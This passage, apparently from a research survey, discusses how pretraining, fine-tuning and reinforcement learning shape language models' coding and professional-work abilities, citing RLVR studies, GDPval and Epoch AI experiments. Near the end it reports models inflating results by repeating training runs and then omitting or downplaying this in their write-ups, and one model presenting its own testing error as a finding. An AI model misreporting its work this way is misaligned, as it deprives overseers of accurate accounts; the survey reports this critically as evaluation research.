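Olmedo gave the modern twin the same fine-tuning, and the *talkie-web-coder* page on Hugging Face reports a score of 5.75%, from three runs that solved 31, 23 and 23 tasks. The twins differ by 1.3 points, or between five and six tasks. That is slightly less than twice the standard error of the difference, based on how much the runs vary, so it could be chance. The standard error covers only the variation from repeating the test, and fine-tuning each model a second time might shift the scores further.

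Before fine-tuning, models trained on the web were far better at Python than their vintage counterparts. After fine-tuning, they were nearly level. The models therefore seem to have learned most of what they needed for these tasks from the fine-tuning trajectories, and training on the web gave surprisingly little lasting advantage. The web-trained models may even have had an unfair advantage, because FineWeb could include discussions of the bugs in the test.

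Modern pretraining may still matter a lot for programming. Both models failed about 95% of the tasks, and a test this hard can't measure differences between weak models well. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) had earlier reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 18.6% for a modern model with only 1.7 billion parameters and 26.8% for one with 4 billion. Those models learned from 400,000 trajectories by a stronger coding model, so more or better fine-tuning data could explain much of the gap. Pretraining on more code than FineWeb contains could also explain some of it.

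The comparison also lacks a control model that starts from random weights and gets the same fine-tuning. Hassid and colleagues built a competent programming model that way, but they used about 100 billion tokens. Olmedo's 100,000 trajectories were each at most 65,536 tokens long, so together they contain no more than 6.6 billion. A model starting from random weights would probably solve almost none of the tasks after so little training, though nobody has tested this. If so, talkie's 20 would be evidence that old books and newspapers teach something useful for learning to program.

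### Courts, patents and letter-writing manuals

Talkie's corpus contains a good deal about how organisations worked. In its court cases, judges decided who bore the loss when fewer goods arrived than were ordered, whether an employee could commit a company to a contract, and what partners owed each other. Patents show how inventors and their lawyers defined their claims, and newspapers covered bankruptcies, strikes and shipping. A model trained on this text could have learned what a credit note is and why a firm might not want the same person to order goods and pay for them.

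Levine and colleagues don't report how much of the corpus each kind of text makes up. The breakdown for TypewriterLM shows that official records are a tiny part of its 54 billion tokens. Books from Harvard's library make up 97.7%, debates of the British Parliament 0.36% (193 million tokens), and proceedings of London's central criminal court 0.07% (39 million). The library books must include works on law and commerce, but nobody has published a count. Companies' internal memos from 1925 are as likely to be missing from training text as those from 2025.

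Levine and colleagues used a separate source from the pretraining text for post-training. They created the first fine-tuning examples from books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, including *The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* (1900). If the chat version of talkie writes an excellent letter asking a supplier to credit 50 missing boxes, it may have learned the form from one of these manuals. The letter would then be poor evidence of what pretraining on court rulings and newspapers taught it, so the base model would be better to test.

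Nobody seems to have tested a vintage model on the institutions of its time. *Chronologic* comes closest, since it draws on trial records and textbooks, but Underwood and colleagues give no separate score for law, commerce or government. The Ukrainian technology site Highload reports in *Вінтажний чат-бот* that Duvenaud has mentioned the aim of studying how people understood laws when they were passed, but no results have appeared.

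Researchers could run such a test with existing materials, since both twins are public and bookkeeping textbooks from the 1920s contain exercises with answers. They could score the two base models by the probability each gives to the right entry for a short delivery, compared with plausible wrong ones. They would need to include questions in both old and modern wording to separate knowledge from style. If talkie matched its twin, that would suggest the basics of office procedure can be learned from old print alone. If it scored much lower, poor transcription would still be a possible explanation.

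A failure by a stronger vintage model would be easier to interpret. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. No larger talkie seems to have appeared by early December. The project's Hugging Face collection lists only 13-billion-parameter models, and *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026) still describes the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

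## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

talkie-1930 learned to repair software from another coding agent's sessions, so it could pick up skills that its own pretraining had not supplied. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at problems they could already solve but teaches them almost nothing new. Later work has found exceptions, and some of the more convincing ones involve long tasks with tools.

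### Learning from a checked answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs tasks whose results a program can check. In maths, the reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. In programming, the reward depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward.

Most of the models that Yue and colleagues studied learned through an algorithm called GRPO. The model makes a group of G attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

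Aᵢ = [rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)] ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

Reinforcement can only work on something the model already does occasionally. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success.

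### One success in a hundred attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish a problem that a model solves rarely from one it never solves. Researchers therefore let the model try many times and estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts were correct, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. With n = 200 and c = 2, pass@1 is 1 − 198/200, or 1%. For 100 attempts:

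pass@100 = 1 − (100 × 99) ÷ (200 × 199) ≈ 75%

A model that fails 99% of the time looks quite capable when it gets 100 attempts. For a proof that a computer has checked, or a program that passes thorough tests, even one success in 200 attempts is hard to explain unless the model has some ability that it seldom uses. Short answers are easier to guess. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

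Even real latent ability may have no practical value. An accounts department pays each bill once, so it can't use a model that correctly withholds payment for the missing boxes in only one attempt out of 100.

### Base models with hundreds of attempts

For maths, Yue and colleagues compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) to versions that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. They used six tests and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and problems that include images, but the starting models for those tests had already been fine-tuned.

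The reinforcement-trained models did better with one attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves, on 2,000 problems from the competition-level collection Omni-MATH. They tested it at intervals on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set:

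| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, accuracy on one attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. But this loss came mostly from longer training. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, and three produced a model marginally better than the base model on Omni-MATH at 256 attempts. All six did on MATH500. So their results are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning made few new problems solvable than that it necessarily makes the model lose any it could already solve.

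The starting models also solved nearly all the problems that the reinforcement-trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

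Guessing could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. On the school maths test GSM8K, the base model had answered 25 of these correctly, though only rarely, and 24 of them had at least one properly reasoned solution. On the AIME, the researchers first removed the problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working. Five of the six hard answers they could judge then showed valid reasoning. These are small samples, but the programming results show the same pattern, and it is almost impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

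A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given, so the size of the network wasn't the limit. In this process, called distillation, the smaller model learns from solutions it might never have produced itself. Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can't easily do the same because there are so many possible texts, and almost all of those that pretraining made unlikely are nonsense that earns no reward.

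### The superficial alignment hypothesis

An earlier paper, *LIMA* (2023), introduced the term "superficial alignment hypothesis" for the idea that later training adds little. It described alignment as teaching a model which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, so the researchers fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with varied subjects but a consistent style.

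Yue and colleagues' results support a related but weaker claim. Reinforcement learning changed much more than format, since it helped models solve problems they usually got wrong. Whether that counts as a new capability depends on the definition, and *LIMA*'s wording doesn't settle it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues complain that the key terms are so vague that defenders and critics can argue about different claims without realizing it. Some defenders point out that a few examples are enough to adapt a model, others that changing a few parameters is enough, and others that a good prompt is enough. Because these claims differ, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed their measure of program length.

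### Problems gained and problems lost

One objection is that the tests left little room for improvement. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) reports that many open base models can solve nearly all of MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME within 1,024 attempts. It collects 181 problems that at least one model of up to 8 billion parameters still failed, including 41 that no tested model solved. The objection applies to MATH-500, where the base model already reached 96.2%, but it doesn't explain the result on Omni-MATH, where the base model left almost a third of the problems unsolved.

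Some problems can also become solvable while the total number of solvable problems falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some became solvable, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. Presumably the model eventually solved a few of the training problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains the losses. If a model has a common wrong approach and a rare right one, training can settle on the wrong one before the model tries the right one. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one.

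A deeper objection is that reliability and ability are hard to separate on long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a model has an independent 80% chance of getting each step of a 50-step task right. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so a test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record the task as unsolvable. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task 7.7% of the time. A practically impossible task has become feasible, although the model has learned no new step. Office work is full of long chains of easy steps, so reliability could matter more there than in competition maths.

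### Varying each stage of training

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new to a model whose training data is secret. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by generating all the data. They pretrained networks of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of word problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Then they applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

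On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on problems of that length and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared if the training problems were too hard. On this account, each side is right about some problems, and reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when the training problems are just beyond what the model can reliably solve.

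A second experiment varied the pretraining data. The same arithmetic problem could be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. When one setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skill to it. At 1%, transfer succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, although every pretraining example in that setting had only two. The 1% figure applies to this tiny artificial corpus and isn't a threshold for business tutorials on the web. But the experiment shows that pretraining on simple material about a subject can determine whether later training works.

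A model may also need some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve its ability to do so. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with problems that chain several calculations together. When the model had first been fine-tuned on chains of two, reinforcement learning taught it to handle chains of three to five. When the fine-tuning data contained no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each calculation separately. The researchers note that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it had, and the conflict remains unresolved.

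### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *ProRL*, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known case that it would. Zhang and colleagues describe *ProRL* as a success on artificial reasoning tasks where the base models were weak.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested a successor, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer within the token limit, getting finished answers right, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. For ProRL v2 on physics problems, with a limit of 8,000 tokens, the whole gain came from finishing more answers. Across the 20 models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any test. Of 144 physics problems that only the reinforcement-trained model had solved, about five (3.5%) held up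 when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

Much of what looks like better reasoning may therefore be shorter reasoning. Yang selected problems on which reinforcement learning had helped models finish within 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, the starting models solved 44% of these problems and the trained models solved 68%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 80%.

This doesn't refute *ProRL*, because all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly by distillation, and Yang's tests covered physics and maths rather than the artificial tasks where *ProRL* reported its clearest gains. Training runs have also grown. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for one model, about what Ettinger and colleagues estimated for training the whole 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Scores on long programming tasks rose with the spending,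 but scores alone can't show whether the model was solving problems that had been beyond its ability.

### Agents that recover from mistakes

An agent gets information from its surroundings as it works, so it may learn things that a model can't learn from repeated attempts at a maths problem. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each question, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the trained model solved 81.

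The trained model solved five questions that the original model missed, and missed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues call this an expansion of what the agent can do, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The trained model was also slightly worse when given a single attempt.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. On four kinds of interactive task, including programming and database queries, reinforcement-trained agents continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew. When the researchers allowed only a few turns per attempt, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

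To find out why, they put a 4-billion-parameter model and its reinforcement-trained version in identical situations and scored each model's next action. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in multi-turn programming and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

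So the agents had mainly learned to recover from mistakes. That is useful in programming, where a failed test does little harm. It helps much less when a clerk's agent has just sent money to a fraudster's account, and Zhu and colleagues warn about irreversible financial operations.

### Base models as agents

Reinforcement learning on long tasks could fail at the start if the base model never completed one. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models can complete such tasks by running six of them as agents without fine-tuning. They gave each model the first three steps of another agent's session on the same task, checked that these didn't reveal the solution, and let it continue for up to 30 steps. The software also gave a short hint if a model repeated itself or tried to submit before changing anything.

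On SWE-bench Verified, with one of two scaffolds, the base models solved between 7.1% and 37.7% of the tasks on a single attempt. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one of the weaker models, solved 7.4% on a single attempt and 24.2% at least once in eight attempts. If reinforcement learning sampled eight attempts per task, about a quarter of the tasks would therefore yield at least one success to reinforce. For the larger MiMo-V2.5-Base, 59.4% of the tasks would.

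Qin and colleagues then compared two of the base models with their post-trained versions:

| Share of attempts (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
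| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models could already search, edit and test, but they often failed to recover or finish. This fits the results on recovery. However, the post-trained models ran in an ordinary scaffold without the borrowed opening steps, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just reinforcement learning. Qwen's base model solved 56.2% of tasks within eight attempts, more than its post-trained model solved in one. MiMo's base model solved far fewer in eight attempts than its post-trained model solved in one, so post-training did more than help the model solve on the first attempt what it could already solve within eight.

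### Teaching agents before post-training

A modern base model's skill as an agent doesn't come only from human writing. Qin and colleagues also tested successive versions of their own 30-billion-parameter model. Before its training data included any recorded agent sessions, it solved 10.15% of the tasks, which is impressive for a model with no deliberate training as an agent. After the next stage, which added such sessions and quadrupled the length of text it trained on, it solved 27.30%. Because that stage made both changes at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the sessions.

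General knowledge does not predict this skill well. *APTBench* (2025) describes six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 whose results on SWE-bench differed by 30 points.

Ordinary text leaves out much of what an agent needs. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) explains that a finished change to a program shows which files the programmer edited, but not how they found those files or what they revised after tests failed. The project reconstructed these steps from public code changes and added real agent sessions, for a total of 73.1 billion tokens of midtraining data. After post-training, its 72-billion-parameter model solved 58.5% of SWE-bench Verified, although it began from a general-purpose base model. In *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for a similar stage for research agents. They think that without it, post-training has to teach a model to act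 and to imitate experts at the same time.

The clearest test of what midtraining adds is *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, in which Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia gave one base model 100 billion tokens of midtraining, with or without agent sessions. They then fine-tuned every version identically:

| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Multilingual (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) |
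|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Code and software records, no agent sessions | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| The same with agent sessions | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Records of human software work, including whole repositories and their histories, added about a point on the first two tests. Most of the gain came from the agent sessions, which made up only 10–15% of the mixture. The total gain from midtraining was still modest, probably because the fine-tuning taught many of the same things. Midtraining may matter more when an agent works in an unfamiliar scaffold. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports little change for a larger model in Nvidia's standard scaffold, but an average gain of 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified in five other scaffolds.

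Earlier training can also greatly reduce how many examples fine-tuning needs. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter model, already trained on software tasks, that solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on 5,016 agent sessions from SWE-smith. Talkie-1930-coder solved 4.48% after fine-tuning on 100,000 sessions from the same collection. Kimi-Dev is more than five times as large, so its earlier training doesn't account for the whole gap, but the gap is far too wide for the fine-tuning sessions to explain.

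The contributions of pretraining and reinforcement to an agent's abilities are therefore hard to separate. Human text supplies the knowledge and enough of the procedure for occasional success, recorded sessions pass on the habits of earlier agents, and reinforcement makes the whole sequence more reliable. Software suits all three because it has public records and automatic tests. To train an agent on the 400 boxes, a developer would have to build a simulated company with orders, delivery records and a bank account. A program could easily reward the agent for withholding payment for 50 boxes, but it could reward caution about the supplier's new bank details only if someone had thought to include a fraud in the simulation.

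## From professional examinations to professional work

People who write professional examinations, like developers who build simulated companies, have to decide in advance which problems to include. In the best-known examination result for a language model, OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which most US states use in licensing lawyers, and had placed in about the top 10% of candidates. Researchers have since moved on to testing models on actual pieces of work, where results depend heavily on how much of the job someone has done before the model starts.

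### GPT-4 and the bar examination

Eric Martínez found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024) that GPT-4's percentile depended on the comparison group. The reported figure seemed to come from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July, and they score lower than candidates in general.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Written part only |
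|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | not estimated |
| July candidates in Illinois | below 69th | about 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score would still have passed in every state that uses the exam. The 15th percentile in the last row is probably the most relevant figure for a client, since people who failed can't practise, but it is also the least certain. Martínez could reproduce the multiple-choice score but doubted the written one, because nobody had graded the written answers under the examiners' usual procedure.

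Multiple-choice questions count for half of the exam and six essays for 30%. Both mostly test general legal rules, which textbooks, court opinions and revision guides explain in many different wordings. The experiments with invented biographies suggest that such varied repetition is close to the best case for learning from text. The last 20% comes from two performance tasks. Each gives the candidate a file of facts, a small library of legal sources and 90 minutes to write something like a memo. These tasks need far less memorised law, and they resemble the later tests of professional work more than the rest of the exam does.

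No part of the exam requires a candidate to get the facts out of a nervous client, or to advise that a lawsuit isn't worth the money. Candidates can also make many mistakes and still pass. GPT-4 did well on the multiple-choice questions despite getting about a quarter of them wrong.

By 2026, examination scores no longer separate the leading models. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, had already nearly aced MMLU. Law now has harder tests. The tests run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, listed in its *All evaluations*, include 120 private assignments from 24 areas of legal practice, supplied by the legal software company Harvey. A model must find the relevant facts in several documents and produce a finished piece of work. An invented citation would have lost a few marks on the bar exam,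 but according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), a single one reduces an assignment's score to zero on the main measure.

### How GDPval turns work into a test

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) is the broadest attempt to test models on work rather than examinations. The researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. GPT-4o labelled every task in the US Labor Department's description of an occupation as digital or not, and the occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This produced 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers and nurses. An occupation can therefore qualify even if much of its work happens away from a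 computer, but the test covers only the work done on one.

Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. About two-thirds of the requests come with at least one file. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average and sent it back for changes. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation, and the published results come from those 220. The median task in this public set would take a professional five hours.

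The researchers gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, so a model could look up an accounting rule it hadn't learned.

### One audit task

In one of the public tasks, the model acts as an auditor at a bank. It gets a spreadsheet of figures on the bank's defences against financial crime in two quarters of 2024, and has to choose which rows to check for accuracy. The instructions set a 90% confidence level and a 10% tolerable error rate. The selection must include rows that changed by more than 20% between the quarters, rows that are zero in both, and rows from particular business units that have had problems before. The instructions also specify which columns the results should go in.

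The list of troubled units is firm-specific knowledge that no model could have learned from public text. Here the model doesn't need to have learned it, because the person who wrote the request included it. In the case of the 400 boxes, the equivalent would be attaching a note about the supplier's December habits to the invoice. The expert also decided that a 20% change was worrying.

What remains for the model is mostly professional knowledge, starting with the size of the sample. A general statistics course teaches a formula for estimating an error rate to within a margin e. With z = 1.645 for 90% confidence and the most cautious assumption about the true rate, p = 0.5, it gives:

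n = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ e² = 1.645² × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 68

An auditor may instead want to know how many rows, n, to check so that, if the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding no errors would be at most 10%.

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.1, so n ≥ 22

"Tolerable error rate" is an auditing term and fits the second calculation better, but a model that has learned mostly general statistics might well use the first. Both formulas also assume a random sample, while the requested rows are chosen because they look risky. The auditor therefore can't use the error rate in the sample to estimate the rate in the whole spreadsheet, and a careful one might note this in the workbook, though the request doesn't require it.

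Published auditing guides cover all of this, so a model could have learned it in pretraining, though a good workbook wouldn't prove that it had. But the task shows that much of a five-hour job can consist of applying general rules once someone else has supplied the specifics.

### What the graders preferred

Patwardhan and colleagues compared models' work with people's by giving experts in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products to rank. A single comparison took over an hour. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

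Experts rated the work of the best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so the professionals were further ahead than it suggests. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on the same measure. The company has since moved to a harder internal successor, GDPval v2, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as having longer workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but that gain doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

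In the original study, the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but didn't deliver it, or ignored the data they were given. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly on formatting. All the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated. Few of these failures seem to come from not knowing an occupation's rules, though graders may notice a missing file more easily than a subtly wrong formula.

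The researchers also asked new experts to review tasks where GPT-5's work had lost to a professional's. The experts most often rated GPT-5's work as acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

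This last figure isn't surprising, because two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time. A less obvious weakness of the benchmark is that a win only shows that a model's work beat one professional's attempt on one occasion, while an employer needs to know whether the work is good enough to use.

### Epoch AI grades its own kind of work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that predicting job automation from complex benchmarks is fundamentally flawed, and uses GDPval as its main example. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, instead gave models work that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output as it would grade an employee's.

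In the version of *We tried to automate Epoch* that Hong, Burnham and Bye published in October 2026, each task had a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the six models, each meeting 65% of the items on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may be meeting the easier items. They point out that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

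The failures are more informative than the average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to work from, but it produced a chart so crowded that the point was hard to see, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

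A second round followed in November, with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also rated their own output above better human work.

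Two Claude models matched a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. A contractor has professional knowledge but hasn't spent years absorbing an organisation's habits, which puts them in roughly the same position as a model. One task is far too little to establish that the gap between contractor and employee comes from firm-specific knowledge, and the contractor's work may have been worse for other reasons.

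The finding that no model passed any task also partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops every task a model masters will contain only tasks that models fail. It would also help to know how often an employee's first draft meets the whole rubric, since organisations send back plenty of human work too.

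The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of two models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, and passed more than twice as many of Harvey's legal assignments. Hong found Fable well ahead in the same month. Some of the difference may come from how the tests were scored. According to International Business Times UK, Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had taken over. But those exclusions can't explain Epoch's result. More likely, competence varies so much with the kind of professional work that a ranking on legal assignments is a poor guide to performance in research or graphic design.

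### Inventing a method and already knowing it

Doing a task to a professional standard mostly means applying existing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch experiment that tested whether models could produce a new method. The experiment used a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a form of post-training in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished training without seeing that paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. The researchers compared each model's improvement with SDPO's.

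On a generous reading, Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure dropped to 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups described the work more favourably. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 said its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion. Either way, a person would have to check everything the models reported.

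Two newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised details of it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method it derived from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never named SDPO as its source, though it had searched the provided code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several discouraging experiments, and neither model matched the original paper.

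Knowing of the method seems to have helped Astra. But Astra was also newer and generally stronger than Sol, so it might have done better on this task even if the paper had never existed. Fable 5.1 had the same hindsight and made little use of it. The experiment involved one invention and only a few models, which is too little evidence to separate the effect of knowing the method from that of general ability.

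Owen and Bye also ran a test that avoids this problem. They gave Fable 5 itself the text of the paper, so any difference from its first result can't be due to a stronger model. It still fell short of the published score, which shows that having the method in writing wasn't enough to reproduce its performance. That supports the part of Ryle's argument that separates knowing a procedure from being able to carry it out, at least for procedures this delicate. However, the test doesn't measure what the paper contributes through pretraining, because the paper was supplied in the prompt. To measure that, researchers would need something like the talkie twins, two models that differ only in whether their training text included the paper.

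### Between an answer and finished work

An examination candidate answers a set question, but a professional also has to decide what to work on, notice what is missing, check the result and satisfy people whose standards may be unwritten. The studies measured some of these tasks far more than others.

These evaluations barely tested whether models can choose a problem. The bar exam and GDPval both supply the problem. Epoch's experiment with SDPO left the method open but fixed the goal and the measure of success. Epoch's research-planning tasks come closest, and there Hong and colleagues found that models could generate promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticises tests of AI research more generally for sticking to narrow tasks with easily verified results. Such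 tasks don't include deciding whether a project deserves an organisation's money.

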